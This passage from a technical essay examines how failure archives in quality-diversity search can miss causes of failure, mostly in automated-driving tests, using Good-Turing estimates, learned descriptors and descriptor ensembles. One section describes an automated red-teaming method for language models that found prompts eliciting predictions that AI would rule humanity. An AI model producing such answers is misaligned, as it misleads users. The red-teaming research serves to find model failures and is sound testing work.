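Agreement with existing rules can't settle the number of groups either. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022), in *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, grouped traffic scenes at city junctions automatically and compared the groups with a rule-based sorting. Accuracy levelled off at 84 per cent at 41 groups. Since the rules served as the reference, the plateau can't reveal a difference between scenes that the rules leave out.

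The numbers in the table have practical limits. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which they aren't on a real motorway. They also capped the simulations at 100,000, far fewer than their accuracy target required, and call the results approximations. The most important limit for a tester is that the network assigns each scene to the nearest category in the catalogue and has no option for "none of these". It would therefore file a new kind of scene under an old category. This is the case r = 0, in which even 300,000 scenes wouldn't help.

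### Counting the kinds seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate avoids having to assume a probability for the unknown category. It goes back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. If n is the number of samples and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen kind is roughly

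U = f₁/n.

This is because a sample removed from the collection would be new to the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, and f₁/n is the share of samples for which this is true.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. He treated each path an input can take through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a library that reads image files, trying 63.6 million inputs. It found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million.

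A related formula estimates the total number of kinds from f₁ and f₂, the number of kinds seen twice:

total ≈ kinds found + f₁²/(2 × f₂).

After 12 hours f₂ was 70, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths, of which the fuzzer had found about 78 per cent. After a week it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18 per cent too high, though it was still a good reason to continue the search.

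Böhme states that his guarantee covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the analysis can recognise. He compares this to an ecologist's net, which misses species smaller than its mesh. In his setting, a separate tool detects crashes, so a crash counts as a new kind even if its path looks ordinary. A failure archive lacks this safeguard because every run in it has already failed. The oracle gives them all the same verdict, so only the descriptor can separate one cause from another.

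Suppose an archive's log contains 1,000 failures and no cell has received exactly one. The Good-Turing estimate is 0/1,000. If someone then sorts the same failures more finely and finds 30 cells with one failure each, the estimate rises to 30/1,000, or 3 per cent, without any new tests. Finer sorting can never lower the estimate, because a failure that is alone in its cell stays alone when the cell is divided. If every failure gets its own cell, the estimate reaches 100 per cent.

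A larger estimate doesn't mean the sorting matches the causes any better. The next table applies the formula to the 2,000 pedestrian failures, again assuming the runs fall at random within their original cells.

| How the team sorts the failures | Expected runs alone in a cell | Good-Turing estimate | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 intervals per axis | 0 | 0% | No |
| 20 intervals per axis | 8 | 0.4% | No |
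| 100 intervals per axis | 1,652 | 83% | No |
| 10 intervals per axis, plus whether the car had stopped | 0 | 0% | Yes |

These figures predict well whether the next failure will land in an empty cell. On the finest grid, it would in fact do so about 82 per cent of the time. But the sorting that separates the two causes gets 0 per cent, the same as the original grid that hides one of them, because each cell in that sorting holds either 18 runs or 2.

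Better estimators don't remove this dependence. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops one with less bias than Good-Turing, but it too uses counts of the kinds already seen.

To use the estimate on an archive, the tester needs to add a counter to each cell, because the archive keeps only the elite. The search also changes its odds of reaching each cell as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that build new inputs from earlier discoveries, much as MAP-Elites does. It also found that an engineer who trusts these estimators might stop orders of magnitude too early.

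The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, checked estimates against real crashes in four programs, using a fuzzer that didn't adapt. The Good-Turing estimate was more than 100 times the measured risk of a new crash in every program, and more than 3,500 times in one. Part of the excess arises because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once, which can't happen in a grid where each run lands in one cell. The rest arises because most new code contains no bug, just as most newly filled cells in an archive may contain no new cause. Their improved estimator cut the error by one to two orders of magnitude but was still at least 38 times too high. Lee and Böhme also replace a count of zero singletons with one, which would give the archive with 1,000 failures an estimate of 0.1 per cent. This is a sensible precaution against a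 false zero, but it doesn't show whether the axes are right.

### Checks from outside the axes

To reveal a missing axis, a check has to use information that the descriptor leaves out. One way is to measure the runs in each cell a second time, with something unrelated to the axes, and see how much they differ. Suppose the pedestrian team logged every failure and now measures the time from first braking to contact. In late-braking crashes it is about 1 second, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In crashes where the car stops and moves off again, it is about 6 seconds, with the same variation. A cell with 18 runs of cause A and 2 of cause B then has a standard deviation of

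√(0.3² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5²) ≈ 1.5 seconds,

five times what late braking alone would produce.

Comparing cells with each other wouldn't reveal the problem here, because every cell contains the same mixture. The team needs a different baseline, such as the spread in results when it repeats one test with tiny changes. It could also plot the times, see that they form two separate clumps, and replay a run from each.

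Roßberg and colleagues provide the nearest measured example. They tested whether scenes in one category led to the same next manoeuvre, using entropy, which is 0 when a category points to a single manoeuvre and 1.585 when all three are equally likely. On scenes outside the training set, the average was 0.56 with 64 categories, 0.53 with 128 and 0.35 with 253. Many categories therefore still mixed scenes with different outcomes, though the largest catalogue mixed them least. The measure wasn't independent because the network had learned to separate the manoeuvres during training, which is probably why entropy on the training scenes was close to zero. Mazouni and colleagues made a more independent comparison on Lunar Lander, where the failures filled more cells but ended in more similar states. However, they compared states across all failures instead of within cells.

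This check misses any cause that the second measure also leaves out, and a team that chooses both measures with the same hazards in mind will probably leave the same causes out of both. It can also raise false alarms, because runs with the same cause may differ widely in ways that don't matter. It requires the discarded runs as well, because a cell that keeps only one elite has no spread to measure.

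Planted faults test the archive more directly. The team adds cause B to the software, logs a flag whenever it triggers, and runs the usual search. It then compares the share of flagged runs among all failures with the share among the elites. If B's crashes are slightly milder than A's, the log might contain 200 flagged failures and the archive one or two, which measures how many failures from a known cause the archive lost. The planted fault must leave speed and angle looking ordinary, or the existing axes will separate it and the test will be too easy. Hawkins and Alexander's driving study planted faults that were easy to trigger, but it didn't include this condition.

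Planting faults can show how badly an archive handles a certain kind of difference, but it can't reveal an unmeasured dimension that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose the dimension before planting a fault along it. Having a different team choose the faults, or putting back old bugs that developers have since fixed, would make the choice depend less on the people who chose the axes. Even then, an archive that keeps 8 of 10 planted faults may not keep 80 per cent of the real ones, since the real ones may be harder to separate.

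Incidents from actual use don't depend on what the testers imagined. Hauer and colleagues give kangaroos as an example of a single new object that can challenge a driving system. A team can compute the descriptor of each incident and look up its cell. If the incident falls outside the grid, the range is too narrow or a label is missing. If it falls into an empty cell, the search has probably missed something that the axes can express. But a numeric grid has a cell for almost everything, so an incident that involves a dimension missing from the grid will often land in an occupied cell. The Cruise car's collision, for example, would have had an ordinary speed at contact, whatever the car did afterwards. The team therefore has to compare the incident with the stored run in its cell and ask whether one repair would fix both.

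Waiting for incidents is slow, and someone may get hurt first. By the same calculation as for the driving scenes, a failure that happens once in 10 million kilometres takes about 30 million kilometres of driving to observe with 95 per cent confidence. Data from flat country are also unlikely to contain what happens in the mountains, as Hauer and colleagues point out. Incidents without a collision may go unrecorded unless someone outside the company counts them, as Austin's school district did.

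Even a well-documented incident doesn't show which axis to add. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the darkness, the distance from a crosswalk, the bicycle and the driving system's changing classification of her could each be an axis. One crash isn't enough to tell which of them would separate the next failure from the ones already stored.

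## Does learning the axes from data remove the tester's assumptions?

If nobody can say which axis is missing, a program might find it by comparing recordings of the runs. A model trained on those recordings computes the descriptor, so the tester doesn't have to name any hazards. But the tester still chooses what to record, how the model learns and which runs it learns from, and any of these choices can create a blind spot.

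### How AURORA learns its axes

AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities) is a quality-diversity search that learns its own descriptor. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) used a version with an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The first half, the encoder, compresses a recording into a few numbers, which become the descriptor. The second half tries to rebuild the recording from those numbers, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt copy.

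AURORA looks for different things a robot can do, so each run tries a new controller, the program that moves the robot. In a failure search, each run would try a new test case instead. The loop works like this:

1. Carry out a batch of runs and record raw sensor data from each, such as a camera picture taken at the end.
2. Feed each recording to the encoder and use the numbers it returns, ten by default, as the run's descriptor.
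3. Store the run if its descriptor is far enough from those already in the archive, or if the run improves on a similar one.
4. Make new runs by changing copies of stored ones, and repeat.
5. After round 10, retrain the encoder on the recordings of all stored runs. Do this again after rounds 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on.
6. After each retraining, recompute the descriptor of every stored run.

Without step 6, the archive would compare numbers from two different encoders. Retraining can also stretch or shrink all distances, so no fixed threshold d for "far enough" would work. AURORA therefore adjusts it after every round:

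new d = d × (1 + K × (number of stored runs − target number)).

With K = 0.000005, a target of 5,000 runs and 6,000 in the archive, the threshold d rises by 0.5 per cent. Every ten rounds, the algorithm takes all the runs out and tries to put them back under the current threshold. Some don't get back in, so a run that counted as new under one encoder can be lost because it looks ordinary under the next.

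### What hand-written axes missed

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 20 times. They compared it with the same kind of search using hand-written descriptors. In one task, a six-legged robot learned to walk to many different places. The hand-written descriptor was its final position, while AURORA received an overhead image made of 12,288 numbers.

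They then measured how far the robot's body ended up tilted, forwards or backwards and to the side, and sorted the tilts into 256 cells. With more than two learned dimensions, AURORA filled significantly more of these cells than the hand-written descriptor. In some repetitions, it found ways to roll the robot onto its back, which most tests of a walking robot would count as a failure. An archive based on final position makes a robot lying on its back compete with one standing on the same spot, but the two look different in a picture.

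With only two learned dimensions, AURORA filled fewer tilt cells than it did with more dimensions, but it still reached a wide range of positions. So the encoder probably used its two dimensions mostly to represent the robot's position, which changes the picture more than its posture does.

In the second task, a robot arm pushed a puck across an air-hockey table. The hand-written descriptor was again the final position, but AURORA received 50 successive positions of the puck. For each square of the table, Grillotti and Cully counted how many other squares the paths ending there had crossed. AURORA's paths were significantly more varied on average. Lehman and Stanley's maze descriptor did not record this kind of difference. But AURORA's ways of reaching each final position were less energy-efficient.

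The third task, a maze, didn't offer this advantage, because the picture of the maze contained no more information than the robot's position. So the gains came from recording more information than the hand-written descriptor used. The researchers chose what to record, including enough information to work out the hand-written descriptor. None of the experiments searched for failures in a fixed agent.

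### A mathematical guarantee

An autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild a recording, which may have little to do with behaviour. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a firmer definition. They describe an agent by its occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state s while taking each action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t).

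The sum runs over all time steps t, and γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. Under standard assumptions, if the agent observes the full state and acts on it alone, its occupancy measure completely describes its behaviour.

AutoQD turns this occupancy measure into a list of 100 numbers by applying randomly chosen cosine functions to the recorded states and actions and averaging the results. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such lists approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between occupancy measures that is zero only if they are identical. The approximation improves with more recorded runs and longer lists.

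With exact distances, the archive would never treat two different behaviours as identical. But a grid can't have 100 axes, so AutoQD keeps only the four directions in which the lists vary most, giving better-performing agents more weight. The theorem doesn't cover this step, and two agents that differ only outside those four directions get the same descriptor.

For a simulated two-legged robot called Walker2d, this meant that the learned axes mostly captured movements of the lower joints, and the search missed gaits that use the upper body. In this case, a person could see the blind spot by watching the robot.

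Brief events are another problem, even with all 100 numbers. Suppose two runs match for 99 per cent of the weighted time and differ completely in the rest, perhaps because one car stays put at the end and the other moves off. Their distance is then at most

0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.014,

while two runs with nothing in common can be up to 1.41 apart. AutoQD divides each axis into ten intervals, so a difference this small would rarely put the runs in separate cells.

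The guarantee is also limited to distinguishing agents that act in one world, whereas a failure search puts one agent into many situations and has to distinguish the runs. A tester could compute the same averages for each run, but they would lose most of the order of events. AutoQD therefore measures difference more soundly than an autoencoder does, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing axes.

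### Do hand-written axes do better?

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-written axes and two versions of AURORA on six simulated robots. One version of AURORA encoded only the final state of a run, and the other encoded the whole run. They sorted every method's results into a grid with the hand-written axes. For five of the robots, these axes recorded how often each foot touched the ground. The table gives the average number of filled cells over three repetitions.

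| Robot | Hand-written axes | AutoQD | AURORA, final state | AURORA, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 918 | 2,046 | 40 | 125 |
| HalfCheetah | 94 | 238 | 66 | 78 |
| Hopper | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| Swimmer | 464 | 1,325 | 447 | 524 |
| Walker2d | 91 | 157 | 151 | 216 |
| BipedalWalker | 89 | 332 | 203 | 222 |

On all six robots, AutoQD filled more cells of the hand-written grid than the search that used those axes directly, possibly because a search can reach some cells only through behaviours that the hand-written axes don't separate. The final-state version of AURORA did better than the hand-written axes on three robots and worse on the other three, and on Ant it filled only 40 cells. The choice of learning method can therefore matter as much as the choice between learned and hand-written axes.

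Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette reached the opposite result in an earlier study, *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023). They searched for pairs of a terrain and a virtual creature able to cross it. One version of the search used two fixed axes, the terrain's greatest height and its average steepness. The other used one fixed axis, the complexity of the network that generated the terrain, and one learned axis, the error an autoencoder made when rebuilding the terrain.

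After 29 runs of each version, the one with fixed axes had filled much more of a finer reference map. That map used the same axes, greatest height and average steepness, so the fixed-axis version had spent the whole search trying to fill the dimensions on which the researchers then judged it. Norstein and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and expected the result. The equivalent in failure testing would be to score every method on a grid of known hazards, which would give no credit for finding an unlisted hazard.

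The fixed axes also led in a second count, which compared terrains directly and recorded each sufficiently different one. This count is fairer, but it adds up differences in height, so it probably favours a search that seeks out tall and steep terrains. Both versions produced about the same number of terrains that the creatures could cross, but with the fixed axes more of these were difficult and fewer were easy.

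This study also used a weak example of a learned axis. Rebuilding error measures how unfamiliar a terrain is to the autoencoder, but two terrains can be equally unfamiliar for different reasons and fall in the same cell. AURORA's descriptor would separate them if the encoder recorded the difference. The study therefore gives good evidence that well-chosen axes help a search cover what those axes measure, but little evidence about finding what they omit.

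### Large differences and dangerous ones

An encoder keeps the differences that help it rebuild recordings. This can go wrong in the pedestrian archive. Suppose the team logs three independent quantities and trains a linear encoder to reduce them to two numbers. Training minimises squared error, so the encoder drops the quantity with the smallest variance.

| Logged quantity | Typical spread | Variance |
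|---|---|---|
| Crossing angle | Standard deviation of 20 degrees | 400 |
| Car's speed on approach | Standard deviation of 10 km/h | 100 |
| Speed at which the car moves off again | 4 km/h in one run in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44 |

The encoder keeps angle and approach speed, the same two axes the team wrote by hand, and discards the only sign of cause B. If the team logged the angle in radians instead of degrees, its variance would fall from 400 to about 0.12, so the encoder would drop the angle and keep the speed at which the car moves off. That change of units alone would let the archive separate the two causes.

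Dividing every quantity by its standard deviation removes this accident, and AutoQD normalises its observations. But this treats variation in every quantity as equally important, which is another assumption. If the log contains ten nearly identical readings of the approach speed, together they still count about ten times as much as a single reading of anything else. A more complex encoder can fit more information into two numbers, but training still does little to make it preserve a rare, small difference.

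Pictures have the same problem. AURORA's pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, so an object that covers four pixels takes up about 0.1 per cent of the picture. A school bus's stop arm could easily be that small, and the rebuilt picture is almost as good if the encoder ignores it.

Testers could steer the encoder towards danger instead. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, added a program that picks the stored runs most useful for a given task. The algorithm then divides a new run's distances to other runs by its average distance to the 15 nearest useful ones. If that average is 0.5, every distance doubles, and the run is more likely to enter the archive. The archive fills up with runs near the useful ones.

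Steering improved the results on the chosen tasks but reduced variety. On a navigation task, for example, plain AURORA found more varied ways of walking than the steered version, though both found more than a search using hand-written position axes. A failure tester could mark the most severe crashes as useful, but if late braking causes the worst crashes, the search would favour late braking.

### The recordings, the training runs and the oracle

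An encoder can't recover information that nobody logged. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the driving software kept changing its classification of her. A team that logs only positions and speeds could train any encoder on them and still not learn that the classification had changed. Logging the software's internal state would help, but someone has to decide which parts to log and how often.

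AURORA learns only from runs it has stored. If the archive drops the few runs with cause B early on, later encoders have no examples from which to learn how B differs from other causes, so the archive will probably drop the next B run too. Recomputing the descriptors doesn't help, because AURORA does this only for runs still in the archive.

An encoder usually rebuilds a run badly if it has seen few similar ones, so bad rebuilding can help identify unfamiliar runs. Grillotti and Cully tried choosing badly rebuilt runs more often as parents of new ones. On the six-legged robot, this improved coverage early in the search, but coverage fell sharply after round 5,000. They suspect that too many outliers had spoiled the encoder's training. For a failure tester, it may be safer to list badly rebuilt runs for a person to watch than to use them to guide the search.

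Learning the axes doesn't change the oracle or the test generator. A learned archive may give an unusual slow collision its own place, but if the oracle ignores slow contact, the run still counts as a pass.

### Letting a program sort the traffic

Researchers have also tried to replace hand-written crash categories with groups found in driving data. Hauer and colleagues, whose completeness estimate depended on a list of scene types, published an automatic grouping method in 2020. According to *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025), the method first applied dynamic time warping to the vehicles' paths, stretching or compressing recordings in time so that similar movements lined up. It then sorted the recordings into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm.

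Time warping makes a slow lane change and a quick one look alike, which is usually what a tester wants. But it can also hide the difference between a car pausing for one second and for ten, and in the pedestrian example the length of a pause can determine whether the car hits someone.

To avoid hand-picked features, Mütsch and colleagues turned 25,000 recorded traffic scenes into networks of roads, vehicles and the relations between them, then trained a model to compress each scene into 128 numbers. The training pushed the model to give nearly the same numbers to two altered copies of the same scene. The alterations randomly deleted relations and properties or added small errors.

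The model learns from these alterations which differences to ignore. One of the relations records that a vehicle must yield to another. Deleting it changes what the driver has to do, but the model is trained to treat both copies as the same scene. In 99.99 per cent of tests, the model placed a scene closer to its altered copy than to an arbitrary other scene. This confirms that the model learned to ignore the differences the researchers chose, but not that they chose the right ones.

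The grouping algorithm in this study can leave scenes ungrouped, but the quality figures cover only the grouped ones. A tester should read the ungrouped scenes first, as with MirrorGuard's uncategorized tasks.

Recent work puts some human knowledge back. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering*, warn that ordinary grouping may overemphasise superficial properties, such as the number of vehicles, and miss that two scenes show the same manoeuvre. They therefore train their model to also predict, from its compressed version of each scene, a rule-based label for how the car's behaviour changed and a score for how strongly each neighbouring vehicle affects the car.

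This should make the groups easier to understand, but it brings back hand-written categories. Their rules also decide what counts as a scene, because a new one starts only when the recorded car changes its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. A car that should have stopped for something but drives past without slowing down doesn't trigger a new scene. These rules suit recordings of competent human drivers better than a search for failures.

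### Categories as the result of the search

Most red-teaming archives for language models start with a list of harms and look for prompts that fit. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, work from Anthropic's Fellows Program, reverse the order and search for the categories themselves:

1. One model proposes a category in plain words, such as questions in Chinese about family roles.
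2. A second model writes many questions that fit the category.
3. The model under test answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a chosen principle. A filter measures how openly each question asks for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find surprising failures.
4. The search combines the ratings into a score for the category and uses it to look for worse ones.

In one version, the scores train the model that proposes categories. In the other, a strong language model looks at the questions that have drawn the worst answers so far and describes what they have in common. The second version names a kind of failure after finding examples of it, whereas a tester drawing a grid by hand has to name the categories in advance.

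Rahn and colleagues tested seven models. For the same number of questions, both versions found categories with higher violation scores than random sampling did. This approach can also find failures that a grid misses. For example, a question about the future of technology was far more likely to get a prediction that AI would rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Few testers would have chosen axes for language, list format and topic, and then looked at that combination.

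The assumptions here lie mainly in the scoring. The researchers used 12 principles from Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, including that the model should not be racist or encourage illegal behaviour. An answer that is harmful in a way these principles don't cover may get a low score, in which case the search would not be steered towards it. The models that propose categories and write questions also learned from public collections of past conversations, which makes unusual new uses less likely to appear. The comparison with random sampling used the score of the best category found, so it doesn't show how many other kinds of failure the search missed.

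### Cells without names

Rahn and colleagues' categories are readable because the search writes them in words. Most learned axes are just numbers. A developer can understand "fast, on the pad" at once, but a learned cell might be defined only by a first number between 0.2 and 0.4. To see what AutoQD had found, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis took the best-performing fifth of each archive, repeatedly picked the agent farthest from those already chosen until they had ten, and watched recordings of them.

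This is a sensible way to sample an archive, but "farthest" is measured along the learned axes. If those axes merge two kinds of failure, the sample may include only one of them. Watching every run takes much longer. AURORA's archive for the six-legged robot had a target size of 5,000 runs, which would take about 83 hours to watch at one minute per run.

Learned axes also make it harder to compare software versions. Grillotti and Cully point out that an autoencoder is likely to encode data differently each time someone repeats the experiment. A team therefore can't say that a cell full of failures last month is empty now, unless it keeps the old encoder. But the old encoder would then be sorting the new version's failures without having been trained on them.

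A team can let learned axes guide the search and then sort the stored runs by named axes for its report. It could also run several learned archives side by side, in case one keeps runs that another drops. Someone still has to choose the named axes. Grillotti and Cully had thought to measure the robot's tilt, so they could report that AURORA had found more body orientations.

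## Do several sets of axes find what one set misses?

A team that can't decide between two descriptors can use both. A descriptor ensemble is a set of descriptors, b₁ to bₖ, each usually with its own archive. Two failures x and y then stay merged only if they share a cell in every archive:

cᵢ(bᵢ(x)) = cᵢ(bᵢ(y)) for every i from 1 to k,

where cᵢ turns the numbers from descriptor i into a cell. One descriptor that tells x and y apart is enough to break the tie.

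In the pedestrian example, the team has the same 2,000 failures as before, and 200 of them come from the car stopping and moving off again (cause B). The table gives the expected number of cells that B holds.

| Archives | Same severities | B's worst case 10% milder | Late braking always worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and angle (100 cells) | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Four archives of 100 cells, none of which records whether the car stopped | 40 | 6 | 0 |
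| Speed and angle, plus speed and whether the car had stopped (120 cells) | 20 | 11.5 | 10 |

Four archives with unsuitable axes still group the runs in four different ways, so each B run has four chances to be grouped with milder crashes. That helps if the two causes are about equally severe. If late braking always causes worse crashes, only an archive that records the stop keeps any B runs, and it needs just 20 cells.

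Several small archives also distinguish fewer kinds of failure than one archive with all their axes. Suppose crashes at high speed in the dark have their own cause, and the team has made speed an axis of one archive and light an axis of another. A fast crash in the dark competes with fast crashes in daylight in the first archive and with slow crashes in the dark in the second. It can lose in both even if no other run combined high speed with darkness. A single grid with all the axes would keep it, but with ten intervals per axis, a grid with four axes has 10,000 cells, while two grids with two axes each have 200 in total.

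### Why one team's descriptors miss the same things

Suppose each descriptor has an even chance of missing a given cause. If the misses were independent, four descriptors would all miss it with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. Now suppose that in 40 per cent of cases the log contains no trace of the cause, so every descriptor misses it, and that in the other cases each descriptor misses it with probability 1/6. A single descriptor still misses half of all causes, but four together miss

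0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.40.

The three extra descriptors lower the risk from 50 to 40 per cent, not to 6. These figures are invented, but a team that writes all its descriptors from one log, with one list of hazards in mind, is likely to be in this second situation. Biagiola and colleagues' merged maps are the extreme case. They came from repeated searches and two simulators, but all used the same two axes, so pooling them preserved more runs without separating any new kinds.

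### Sharing runs, taking turns and switching

Pugh and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement in *Quality Diversity*. They gave MAP-Elites two grids, drew equal numbers of parents from each, and offered every new run to both. One grid sorted runs by where a simulated robot ended up in a maze, and the other by the compass direction it mostly faced in each fifth of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. They ran 15 versions of several search methods 20 times each in three mazes and scored all of them on the direction grid.

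Measuring every method the same way makes the comparison unusually fair. A method that used both descriptors was among the best in all three mazes. In the hardest maze, searches driven only by direction rarely got far, so they did worse on the direction grid than searches driven only by end position. Runs kept for their end position were apparently good starting points for filling the direction grid. An axis that tracks how close the agent comes to failing, such as a car's average position in its lane, might help a failure tester in a similar way.

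The second descriptor also had a drawback in the hardest maze, where the two best methods that used only the end position got significantly further towards solving every route than the methods that used both descriptors.

The search can also alternate between archives, offering each new run to only one archive and moving to the next after a while, so each gets its own share of the tests. A third option is a single search that switches descriptors as it goes. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2013) tested this with five measures of how differently two robots behave, on a ball-collecting task and a six-legged walker. Using several measures in one run improved performance, and switching between them at random worked better than averaging them. Switching also took less computing, since averaging needs all five measures every time.

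Averaging may do worse because it dilutes a difference that only one measure detects. If two runs are identical by four measures and 1 apart by the fifth, their average distance is 0.2, the same as for two runs that are 0.2 apart by all five. Switching between measures uses the full distance of 1 a fifth of the time.

In *Blending Notions of Diversity for MAP-Elites*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis sort solutions into a grid along one dimension and choose parents to reward diversity along another. In a failure search, this could push the tests towards unusual values of the second dimension, but a run that differs only there would still need the best score in its cell to be kept.

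### Four archives for one walker

The most detailed experiment on parallel archives is in Cazenille (2021), *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms*. His algorithm, MC-AURORA, runs several archives at once, each with axes learned by its own autoencoder, as in AURORA. He tested it on Bipedal Walker, looking for controllers that walk well. Every version had 2,500 cells in total across its archives and a budget of 100,000 evaluations after 10,000 random ones. He ran each version 20 times.

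Cazenille also used hand-designed axes for comparison. The single archive recorded distance and body angle. The set of four added an archive for joint force and jumping, and a separate archive for each leg's hip and knee angles. Good walkers often appeared in several archives, so he counted each distinct solution once.

| Archives | Share of cells filled, counting distinct solutions | Average correlation between axes |
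|---|---|---|
| One hand-designed | 43.8% | 0.58 |
| Four hand-designed, sharing every run | 57.7% | 0.58 |
| Four hand-designed, taking turns | 37.0% | 0.66 |
| Four learned, sharing every run | 60.6% | 0.33 |
| Four learned, taking turns | 77.2% | 0.30 |

With hand-designed axes, four archives did better than one when they shared their runs, but worse than one when they took turns. Taking turns gave each archive only 25,000 evaluations, and the search threw away runs that another archive would have kept. With learned axes, taking turns worked better than sharing, because sharing spread the same good walkers through all four archives. Copies matter less in a failure archive because they only add some reading time, whereas a discarded run may have been the only example of its cause. Sharing is therefore probably the safer choice for testers.

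The percentages don't show which set of axes found the most varied walkers, because Cazenille measured each one's coverage on its own grid. He suggests that distance and body angle produce a sparse grid, so part of the rise from 43.8 to 57.7 per cent may come from adding grids that are easier to fill. He also gave the learned axes an advantage by stretching their values to spread evenly from 0 to 1, which lets a search fill nearly every cell. *Loreley* (2026) describes a system that improves whole software projects and gives each of several parallel searches its own learned axes. It reports coverage of 14 to 17 per cent and warns against ranking its tasks by those figures because the axes differ.

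The experiment also provides little evidence about failures. The fitness function rewarded walking forward and subtracted 100 points for a fall, so a fall could stay in a cell only until a higher-scoring walk replaced it.

### What nine learned archives add

Cazenille then varied the number of learned archives, k. The next table gives the QD-score for distinct solutions, with multiple archives taking turns. The last column divides the standard deviation for one archive by √k, which is roughly the value to expect if the total were the sum of k equal parts that vary independently.

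| Learned archives (k) | Mean QD-score | Standard deviation between runs | 94/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 603 | 94 | 94 |
| 4 | 505 | 47 | 47 |
| 6 | 591 | 35 | 38 |
| 9 | 604 | 31 | 31 |
| 25 | 446 | 9 | 19 |

Searches with nine archives scored no higher on average than searches with one, but their scores varied far less. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single learned archive would end below 500 about once in seven attempts, and nine archives less than once in a thousand. This matters to a team that can run only one search. With 25 archives of 100 cells each, the average fell sharply.

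With up to nine archives, the variation shrinks almost exactly as predicted in the last column. The extra archives therefore seem to help mainly by protecting against one badly trained encoder. They can't recover information that none of the encoders received. To simplify the training, Cazenille averaged the walker's sensor readings over blocks of 30 time steps before any encoder used them, so a stumble lasting three steps makes up a tenth of one averaged value for all nine encoders.

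Bossens and Tarapore, who develop a rival method, call MC-AURORA's gains in QD-score minor compared with their own method's gains in average fitness. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different problems and different scores.

### Axes that repeat each other

The correlations in Cazenille's first comparison help explain the hand-designed set's weak results. Correlation measures how well one axis predicts another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), ignoring the sign. At a correlation of 0.58, one axis accounts for about a third of the variation in another. The clearest case was the two leg archives, whose filled cells looked like mirror images, presumably because a walking robot's two legs do much the same thing. A quarter of the cells therefore went to an archive that nearly repeated another.

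Cazenille also tried to train the encoders to differ. The usual training only reduces the rebuilding error, E. He subtracted a bonus D for differences between the encoders:

loss = E − λ × D,

with λ = 1. He tried several definitions of D. For four archives taking turns, the best of them raised the QD-score from 505 to 540 and lowered the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.25. Choosing a good number of archives made more difference. One variant, meant to make the axes more alike, also lowered the correlation slightly, so the bonus doesn't do quite what its formula suggests.

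### Letting a second search choose the axes

Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution*, leave the choice to an outer search, which looks for axes while an inner search looks for solutions:

1. The user supplies a long list of measurements for each run, and a goal that scores a whole archive.
2. The outer search proposes ten sets of axes. Each is a small neural network that combines the measurements into a few numbers.
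3. Each set of axes sorts the runs in a database of up to 500,000 earlier results into a new archive, without any new simulation.
4. MAP-Elites extends all ten archives and adds its new runs to the database.
5. The outer search scores the archives and proposes new axes, guided by the best ones.

A simulated six-legged robot had to walk far with damaged legs or over obstacles. On obstacle courses not used in the search, the controllers in the tuned archives covered 2.7 to 4.2 metres on average, compared with 2.4 metres for AURORA's. But the tuned archives had shrunk to about 100 controllers, while AURORA's kept 3,000 to 4,000.

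Bossens and Tarapore wanted small archives of reliable walkers, so shrinking the archives did no harm. A failure tester who copied the method with average severity as the goal would favour archives that hide milder failures. If the worst crashes in two cells score 90 and 40, their average is 65. Axes that merge the two cells raise the average to 90 and hide the milder failure. A better goal would be to keep as many planted faults as possible, though the tuned archive may fit those faults too closely. Archives tuned on two kinds of leg damage averaged about 6.8 metres on those kinds and 4.2 to 4.5 metres on others.

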